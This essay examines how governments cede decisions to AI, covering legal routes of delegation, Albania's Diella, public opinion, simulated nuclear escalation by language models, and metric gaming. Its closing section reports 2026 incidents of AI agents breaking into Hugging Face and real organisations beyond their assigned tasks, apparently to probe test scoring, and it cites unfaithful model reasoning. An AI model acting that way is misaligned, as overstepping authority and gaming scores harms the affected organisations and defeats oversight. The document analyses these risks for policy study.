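The study examined decisions at a real agency, so it is more informative about government than an experiment with volunteers. Conditions there were fairly favourable to human review, because the workers had done the job before the algorithm arrived and handled calls one at a time. They still missed some wrong scores, and the study does not show whether people who had only ever worked with the algorithm would have done as well. Even so, it contradicts the view that reviewers inevitably come to approve whatever an algorithm recommends.

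More time alone would not make human approval a real check. If a benefits office gave a caseworker half an hour per file but only the system's summary to read, she would spend that time on evidence the system had selected. If she had the full file but needed her manager's permission every time she rejected a recommendation, and her manager had a target for stopped payments, she might find errors and approve the recommendations anyway.

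At Minab, these conditions existed in different parts of the same organisation. The analyst who noticed the changes to the site had looked at it independently, years before there was any time pressure. But the analyst's note never reached the database the targeting staff used, and the people who could have removed the school from the list did not know a colleague had already found the mistake.

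## How legal authority passes to a machine, and whose consent is missing

The law did not change at Minab, where commanders kept the authority to decide that they had before the software arrived. But a government can change who may lawfully decide, or let software do the work of officials who have left. The four main ways that authority passes to a machine differ in who has to agree first.

| Route | Who must agree | Who can object | When it ends |
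|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-delegation | The official who holds the power | The few people who know about it | When that official or a successor withdraws it |
| Emergency powers | The head of government, sometimes with a later vote | Legislators and courts, usually afterwards | On a date fixed by law, unless the government renews it |
| Ordinary administrative delegation | The legislature, then an agency | Anyone the decision affects, by appeal | When the legislature repeals it or the agency stops |
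| Substitution without a legal act | Nobody, beyond those who approve budgets and purchases | Almost nobody, since no act exists to challenge | When the agency hires people again |

### Pre-delegation

In the best-documented precedent, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior commanders in May 1957 to use nuclear weapons without a further order if an attack left no time to reach him, according to declassified papers published by the National Security Archive. Detailed instructions followed in 1959. Only Eisenhower had to agree to the authorisation. Congress did not vote on it, and the public could not object because it stayed secret for decades.

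Eisenhower's advance authorization for commanders to use nuclear weapons outlasted his presidency. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, and Lyndon Johnson did not narrow it until 1968. A grant of authority that needs no renewal continues by default, so a president can inherit one he would never have made.

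A president could pre-delegate launch authority to an AI system much as Eisenhower did to his commanders. But the commanders held offices, could judge for themselves whether his conditions were met, and could face a court martial if they judged badly. Because software holds no office, a launch by an AI system would probably count in law as the president's own order, given in advance and without knowledge of the facts.

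### Emergency powers

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency alone but must name the statutory powers he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran was still in force more than four decades later, because every president since has renewed it.

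Emergency powers belong to officials, so an emergency does not in itself give software any authority. It mainly excludes people who would otherwise have a say. A US federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but it can skip this step for "good cause". An agency under cyberattack might use that exception to let a system disconnect private networks before their owners have heard of the plan.

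Governments sometimes automate decisions in a crisis without any emergency law. When the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust teachers' proposed grades. It lowered almost 40% of them. Students protested, and the government dropped the adjusted grades four days after releasing them. Ofqual's model was far simpler than modern AI, but the case shows when objections work. Hundreds of thousands of families got their results on the same day and could compare them with what teachers had expected. When a benefits system refuses people one at a time, they have neither advantage.

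### Ordinary administrative delegation

Some legislatures gave legal force to computers' decisions long ago. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions that would otherwise fall to the Secretary of State, as long as an official is responsible for its operation. Under Australia's Migration Act, the minister can arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions, which then count as the minister's own. Germany's general law on administrative procedure is stricter, and since 2017 has allowed fully automated decisions only where another legal provision permits them and officials would have no discretion.

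When the British Parliament passed the 1998 Act, its members were presumably thinking of programs that followed fixed rules, but the Act's wording does not distinguish such programs from language models. A ministry could therefore argue that Parliament has already agreed to the use of language models, even though hardly any members had imagined it at the time.

Without such a law, a court may find that a machine's output is not a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to release him from interest on his tax debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The ruling preserved the principle that people make the decisions, but it also meant the tax office was not bound by the letter.

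### Substitution without a legal act

In the last route, authority passes to software without a statute, declaration or order. Suppose an office of 30 caseworkers buys software that drafts decisions on claims, then loses 20 people it can't replace because of a hiring freeze. The remaining ten sign most drafts unread, so their approval is nominal. Parliament approved the budget, managers approved the freeze, and the IT department bought the drafting tool. Each could have refused its own part, but nobody asked any of them whether software should decide claims.

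The transfer of power itself is hard to challenge because there is no signed, dated decision for a court to annul. People can only contest its effects, as when a claimant appeals against a refusal or a union fights the job cuts.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella ("sun") as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had been an assistant on the government's online services portal. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the presidential decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, but did not list Diella as a member.

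Diella has no legal powers of its own. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of two decrees, but the court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court considers Diella a platform for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court held that a technological system cannot create, expand, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to officials, and that responsibility always stays with the official who holds the power. It also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

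These principles are strong, but the court stated them in a case it declined to decide on the merits. It found that it could not review the decrees in the abstract because they were addressed only to the prime minister and set no general rules. It also found that a fifth of parliament's members could not bring a dispute about the division of powers unless they showed that one of their own powers was at stake. The decrees remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026).

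According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image. A third judge agreed with the result but thought the court had answered questions nobody had asked, which might stop others from raising them later. It is still unclear who in Albania could challenge such an arrangement before it affects a particular tender.

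Diella's role also seems to be much smaller than its title suggests. In October 2025 DW quoted an IT specialist who called it "just a chatbot". Rama has denied giving it final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays reporting by the Spanish newspaper El País. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that in late 2026 he presented a new centralised procurement system in which AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, with a virtual file on each business managed through Diella. A second system, Gjoni, is to join Diella. Rama promised that anyone with concerns could still check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

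Diella could gain real authority through risk analysis without any further decree. If officials always set aside the bids it marks as risky, its ratings determine who can win. Much would then depend on the people who run it. Prosecutors have placed the head and deputy head of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest in a corruption case involving alleged bid-rigging. The accusations that Digi24 describes do not include tampering with Diella. Still, using an algorithm does not make tenders incorruptible, because the people who maintain it can have relatives and friends to favor.

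### The Emirates and the United States

In 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The government also set up an office to draft and revise laws with AI, and expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed set a target of running half of the government's sectors, services and operations on AI agents within two years.

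The cabinet seat is advisory and carries no vote, so it transfers no formal authority. The agentic target could change much more. Because it is measured in services and operations, the government could meet it by automating licence renewals or by automating refusals of residence permits. Only the refusals would raise serious questions about consent. Few people could block either kind of automation. The Federal National Council, the country's nearest equivalent to a parliament, has 40 members, half of them appointed, and can only advise on legislation.

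In the United States, authority is passing to AI mostly through ordinary delegation and substitution. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory, updated in April 2026, that lists 3,611 uses of AI by federal agencies. The agencies classed 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact, which under the White House budget office's guidance means that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, keep them under human oversight and give people a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

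The 445 uses are probably the best public list of places where the US government might be ceding decisions, but the number does not show that it has done so. Even when a system is a principal basis for a decision, an official can still examine the decision properly, given enough time and information.

Staff cuts make that less likely. Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, notes that agencies are adopting AI while the administration reduces their expert workforce and makes some career officials easier to dismiss. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect the heads of independent agencies from removal by the president. An official who refuses to adopt a system, or keeps overruling one, now has less protection from dismissal.

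ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) describes an early example, a program that used AI to mark contracts for cancellation. An engineer on the administration's cost-cutting team wrote it. The program read only the opening part of each contract and badly overstated the value of many. The Department of Veterans Affairs replied that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any. No statute had authorised software to judge which services veterans need, but by the department's account no such statute was required, because employees still made the decision.

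### What domestic law forbids

The American nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand its power to others. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In practice this limit has been weak. The Court struck down grants of power to the executive for lack of such a principle only in 1935, in two rulings on provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act. Caputo notes that the Court declined to revive the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

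That case also involved a private company that works out how much telephone carriers must pay into a subsidy fund. The company's projections take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement because the Commission keeps the power to decide. By the same reasoning, an agency might satisfy the doctrine by keeping the right to overrule its software, even if it almost never does so, because the test concerns formal rather than real authority.

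The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is also less strict than it sounds. Its 2023 version requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not include manual control. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for an hour could therefore comply without approving any individual strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming fire are exempt, which seems reasonable. But the deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need, so urgency, the usual argument for removing human approval, can also justify skipping the review of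 that decision.

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, unlike the ban in the Senate committee's 2026 draft. It also covers carrying out the decision more than making it, so a president who acted on a false warning produced by AI would still be taking a positive human action.

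European law covers much more of civil administration. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. A stricter rule, that two people must confirm a result, applies only to remote biometric identification, with exceptions. DW overstates the Act when it describes it as requiring a human decision-maker to sign off every algorithm that influences public administration, because the general duty is only to make oversight possible. Public procurement isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 might not apply to a system like Diella.

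The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where the pressure to decide quickly is greatest. Most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review.

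Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The last exception matters most for governments, which can authorise their own automated decisions by statute as long as the statute includes suitable safeguards.

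The word "solely" seems to let agencies escape the rule by adding a nominal approval. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to lenders and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Unlike the US Supreme Court in *Consumers' Research*, the EU court looked at who in effect determines the outcome, which is much closer to what ceding a decision means.

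### Administrative law as a model

Legislatures have long had to delegate to bodies that know more than they do and may drift from the legislature's purpose. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) therefore proposes American administrative law as a model for delegating to AI. The paper is about governing AI itself, such as setting the level of risk at which a company must test its model more thoroughly, but most of the reasoning would also apply to decisions about benefits or visas.

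Caputo suggests that people should delegate to an AI system only for a specific purpose, with guidance as clear as an intelligible principle. The Supreme Court also requires Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency power over "major questions". Caputo thinks some AI matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, might need the same caution. People would design the rules for these matters themselves, or closely instruct and oversee any AI that designed them. An AI could still research a threshold, while an accountable person decided whether to accept it.

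Caputo's most useful idea is to review AI systems the way courts review agencies whose science they cannot assess. Judges can still check that the agency considered the evidence, answered public comments and gave its true reasons, not excuses invented afterwards. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting models might eventually reveal more about a system's reasons than courts learn about an official's.

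At present, a model's stated reasons can be misleading. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may differ. Human officials also hide their reasons, but a court can question them under oath, and they can lose their jobs for lying. Software can't be fired, so any penalty has to fall on the people who adopted it, as the Albanian court also held.

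In his 2026 article Caputo turns to AI inside government agencies and makes three more concrete proposals:

- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, as part of the official record of a decision.
- An update that in effect changes the rule a system applies would require the same procedure as changing the rule openly.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to set standards, and less to claims of expertise.

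The second proposal would help with old authorisations like the 1998 British Act, because a ministry could not replace a fixed-rule program with a language model under the same permission. But it could be slow. Caputo describes a recent revision of an American air-quality standard that took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. A government that turned to AI to save time will not want to go through that for every software update. Caputo answers that agencies can reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the work grows more slowly than the number of cases. Reuse sounds plausible for benefits claims, but less so for rare decisions in a crisis.

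### Can a legislature give its power away?

John Locke gave the classic argument that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws. In section 141 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he wrote that the legislature has only the power the people granted it, which is "to make laws, and not to make legislators". The people agreed to obey laws made by certain persons in certain forms, so those persons cannot appoint others to make laws instead. If he is right, only the people, and not a parliament, could lawfully turn lawmaking over to an AI system, however wise the system was.

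Locke's argument concerns making laws, whereas most of the decisions in question apply laws or direct armed forces. In section 160 he also observed that legislatures are usually too numerous and too slow to execute the laws, and he accepted that the executive must sometimes act for the public good without legal direction. Legal scholars disagree about what he meant by a transfer. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue that he and the American founders opposed giving legislative power away permanently but had no objection to a grant that the legislature could take back. On that reading, a parliament could let an AI system write detailed regulations as long as the parliament could still revoke the power.

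John Danaher's objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) does not depend on who granted which power. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. He argues as follows:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand how they are made. Good results are not enough.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less able to do either.
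3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher draws on an older debate about rule by experts, in which the philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. Danaher is pessimistic about both resisting algorithmic government and accommodating it. Resistance would give up benefits, while human review and better explanations might not keep pace with more complex systems.

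A defender of delegation could reply that few citizens understand how a tax office works now, and fewer take part in it. An automated office should be compared with the existing bureaucracy, which might itself do badly on Danaher's test. This reply weakens his argument against automating the tax office, but it gives less reason to automate decisions that parliament openly debates.

There is also a case for delegating decisions to AI. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than their own judgment would. An AI system that allocated hospital beds well enough might meet that test. Public authorisation could be added as it is for central banks. An elected parliament sets the bank's goal, such as low inflation, appoints or approves its governors and can change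 the law if it dislikes the results, but it does not vote on interest rates. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American law could accommodate machine learning in a similar way, because people choose an algorithm's goal and express it in precise mathematical terms.

The case for giving an AI system authority is strongest when results are visible and mistakes can be corrected, as with allocating hospital beds. It is much weaker for entering a war, because nobody can check the system's record on comparable wars, and revoking its authority afterwards would not undo the harm. Raz's and Danaher's arguments conflict even when the results are good. Suppose an AI system makes half as many errors as officials do in awarding disability benefits, but nobody can explain its decisions. Raz's argument supports using the system, since claimants are more likely to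 get what they are owed. On Danaher's argument, claimants still lose the ability to understand or influence how the state treats them.

### Whose consent, and what kind

Officials, legislators and the public can each agree to delegate a decision, but one group's agreement does not show that the others agree. According to Chin and colleagues, a person or group has control only if it can keep changing its goals after first setting them. A minister who can reconfigure a visa system next week meets that condition. Legislators who approved its budget three years ago may not, and the applicants never do. The applicants are the people the system affects most, but most of them are foreigners who cannot vote, so they cannot be said to consent through elections, as citizens usually are.

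Consent can also be defective when the right people give it without knowing what they are agreeing to. A legislature that believes caseworkers examine every file has not agreed to let software decide alone. Only the few people who knew about Eisenhower's secret instructions could have agreed to them.

Urgency can also force consent. If ministers tell parliament that the electricity grid will fail tonight unless an AI system takes over, a yes vote still has some value, as does a patient's consent to emergency surgery. But the vote justifies only what the emergency requires. In September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the US Congress authorised force against those responsible, with one dissenting vote. Presidents relied on that authorisation for more than two decades to use force in countries and against groups that hardly anyone had in mind when it passed.

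The hardest case is consent that the system itself has influenced. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to summarise public comments on whether to give that system more authority. If the summary presents complaints about errors as isolated incidents, officials may sincerely conclude that the public approves, even if nobody intended to deceive them. A minister could be misled in the same way if she asks a trusted system whether she still needs the staff who check it. An agency could reduce this risk by having people who do not depend on the system prepare the case against giving it more authority.

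### A survey of the public

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested whether people feel that they lose control when a government uses AI. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom online, balanced the sample to resemble the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198.

Each participant read three short texts, on tax administration, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of granting bail. For each topic, they saw one of five versions, chosen at random. One described how people do the work now. Another described AI doing it and stressed the advantages. The other three described the same advantages and added a paragraph about one problem: the state could become dependent on the system, people might be unable to contest its decisions, or nobody could properly assess how it reached them. Participants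 then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control, each from 1 to 7, and said whether the state should use more or less AI.

When participants read only about the benefits, their trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but their sense of losing control also rose by 0.36 points. When they also read about a problem, trust fell below its level in the human version. The sense of losing control averaged 4.14 in the human version and between 5.36 and 5.43 in the three versions that mentioned a problem. Between 66% and 71% of participants who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI, while 45% of those who read the human version wanted it to use more.

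Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". Early efficiency gains win support, which leads to wider use, which makes people more aware of the costs. The experiment supports the last step but did not follow anyone over time. It recorded people's reactions minutes after they read texts about hypothetical situations, and people can feel they are losing control without actually losing it.

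The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the reaction was about AI. No version described a human office that had become more efficient, so the extra trust may be a response to better service. Nor did any version describe human officials whose decisions people could not understand or contest, and participants might have disliked that just as much. The experiment does show that public support can depend heavily on what people know. If a government told citizens only about faster service before surveying them, it could report approval that would largely disappear once they learned that they might be unable to challenge a decision.

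## What can go wrong when no human approves

Automated decisions can harm the public even if it knowingly consents to them. Automated systems on opposing sides may escalate a conflict that neither government wanted. A system may pursue a goal its government did not intend, or many offices may make the same error because they use the same model. Some harm may also occur for which no person can fairly be blamed. Human officials have caused versions of all these failures without machines, so the useful comparison is how often people and machines fail and how bad their worst failures are.

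### Escalation between automated systems

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats that can fire without approval. A mistake could grow as follows:

1. A sensor on one boat mistakes a distress flare for a missile launch.
2. The boat fires at the vessel that sent up the flare, as its operating limits allow.
3. The other navy's systems detect real gunfire and answer with a heavier strike.
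4. The first navy's systems now detect a real attack, and hit the base it came from.
5. By the time officers on either side learn about the flare, both sides have dead sailors and a reason to continue.

Only the first step involves a misreading. After that, the systems may follow their rules correctly at every step. Better sensors might therefore prevent the first shot, but they would not stop the exchange once it had begun. Trading programs produced a similar feedback loop in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

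When strikes follow each other quickly, people have no time to interrupt the escalation. Suppose each strike has a 90% chance of provoking a heavier one. The chance of five such replies in a row is then 59%. If leaders have time to talk between strikes and end the exchange half of the time, each strike has only a 45% chance of provoking another, and the chance of five in a row falls to about 2%.

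The American research institute RAND explored this danger with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report on crises fought with conventional weapons. Players could choose how autonomously their forces acted, and they used this choice to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that nobody had intended. Signaling resolve this way is worrying because it gives a government a reason to loosen human control at the most dangerous moment, when it most wants to look determined.

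RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals rivals send each other, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain who sees an enemy ship turn away may guess that its commander wants to end the confrontation, while a targeting system may register only a change of course. RAND called the report exploratory. Its wargame shows how machines could escalate a crisis by accident, but it doesn't measure how often they would.

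### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since let language models play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of the same model ran eight fictional nations. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even in a scenario that began without conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

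These models are now several generations old. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the model that escalated most was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback. A government would be unlikely to use such a model.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other and against themselves, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

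| What happened | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least one side made nuclear signals, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons | 100% |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 95% |
| At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 95% |
| At least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 76% |

The 95% figure became well known, but reports of the study differ on what it counts. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to the use of weapons. Payne gives 95%, or 20 of the 21 games, for both. The university also calls tactical use "less common" than signalling, which is true of each model separately (they used tactical weapons in 64% to 86%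 of their games) but not of the number of games in which at least one side did so.

The figure for tactical use counts every option at that level or above, including two that are only threats against cities, so a few of the 20 games may have involved no nuclear explosion. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of these cases, the game's random accidents had pushed the model's choice further up the scale, and in the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

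Two other results seem more important than the 95% figure. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or withdrawing, however badly it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines also seemed to increase escalation. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. This is relevant to delegation because governments are most tempted to let machines decide when time is short. However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

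### What these simulations cannot show

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. In one scenario, both sides were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that escalated under these conditions may have been playing the game well, so its choices are weak evidence of what it would do if it were protecting a real country.

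*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and got much calmer results. It gave eight models 76 crises, without a score or a live opponent, and asked them to recommend one of five responses to each. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, and nuclear threats between 8% and 22%. GPT-5.2 was the only model in both studies, so the choice of models may explain some of the difference, but the format probably explains much of it.

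Small changes in wording also affect how often models escalate. In the eight models that *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested, a text stressing coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7% to 28.6%, while a text about basic norms of international law left it almost unchanged at 10.9%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes, such as asking the model to reflect before it acts, greatly reduced violent escalation.

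Because wording affects how these systems behave, a government could choose instructions that make its system more restrained. But a system might pass every test and then behave differently because a frightened official described the crisis in more dramatic words. Answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

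Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people, so their results cannot show that a model is more dangerous than a president. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison by giving the same fictional US-China crisis to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

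The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways but not others. All three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired at first, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon choose targets. The models also behaved much the same whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were poor stand-ins for particular people. Payne cites this study as evidence that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people, but Lamparth and colleagues claimed only that the models can be more aggressive.

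Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models are evidence about the models but tell us very little about how human leaders would behave in a war. They suggest that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely become training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie admit that it is hard to know how such material affects a model.

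No government is known to be planning to put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The simulations are therefore more relevant to cases where humans approve decisions in name only than to a machine launching missiles by itself.

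### How people compare

The political scientist James Johnson argues that AI tools will be fundamentally destabilising if they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition in strategic decisions. But human intuition has a poor record. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's combat system had recorded it climbing. In October 1962 President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb and invade Cuba, unaware that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons.

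If a machine on the *Vincennes* had used the recorded altitude to decide whether to fire, the passengers might have lived. Machines may well make fewer errors than frightened people in single engagements like this. However, the disaster did not start a larger war. Iran's leaders had time to consider their response, and within weeks they accepted a ceasefire in their separate war with Iraq. An automated Iranian force might have fired back before anyone knew what had happened. Automation could therefore make a larger war more likely even if it reduced the number of mistaken attacks.

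### When the target comes apart from the purpose

An AI system can also harm the government using it when there is no opponent. Governments usually want things that are hard to measure, such as safety, so they give the system a measurable target. The target may have been a good guide in the past, but a system that searches for ways to raise its score may find some that do nothing for the original purpose, or damage it. This problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

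Suppose a ministry lets an AI system direct rescue boats during a severe flood because calls for help are arriving faster than dispatchers can handle them. The purpose is to save lives, and the system's target is a short average time between a call and a completed rescue. This target worked well in earlier floods, when dispatchers tried to reach everyone and faster rescues meant more survivors.

In the new flood, 90 calls come from a city, where each rescue takes half an hour. Another ten come from a remote valley, where the water is rising fastest and each rescue takes five hours. If the boats reach everybody, the average rescue takes 57 minutes. If the system leaves the valley until last, the average for completed rescues stays at 30 minutes while the boats are busy in the city. While the ten callers in the greatest danger wait, the minister's screen shows an operation that is almost twice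 as fast, which gives her no reason to intervene.

A dispatcher who had to approve each assignment might have asked about the valley, but she might also have missed the problem, because each boat sent to the city was a reasonable choice by itself. Human approval catches this kind of failure only if somebody looks at the whole operation.

Inaccurate measurement alone would do less damage. Suppose the system compares many plans, and each plan's score is its true value plus a random error of about the same size. On average, half of the winning plan's advantage over a typical plan is real and half is luck. If the system compares 1,000 plans instead of ten, both halves roughly double. The ministry's plan then falls further short of its score, but it is still a better plan. In the flood, however, neglecting the valley improves the score because it harms the purpose. A more capable system is more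 likely to find such a plan, so greater capability can make the result worse.

Defenders of delegation can reply that this describes traditional software better than modern AI. Officials can tell a language model in plain words to save as many lives as possible, and the model may well output a question about the valley without being told to. But developers still train such models on tasks with measurable scores, so a model may learn to seek a high score in ways its developers did not want.

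People also pursue targets at the expense of the targets' purpose. In the early 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) describes how some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, which delayed the start of the four hours. Hospital staff generally know when they are doing this, and some complain. An automated system might use the same trick everywhere at once without anyone recognising it.

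### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 are evidence that current AI agents sometimes do things people have not authorised. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. Nobody had asked the agents to do that, but it makes sense for a system that has learned to pursue scores.

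Other developers and testers reported similar behaviour. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests with faulty set-ups, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network. The model carried out an attack outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

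In September OpenAI shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

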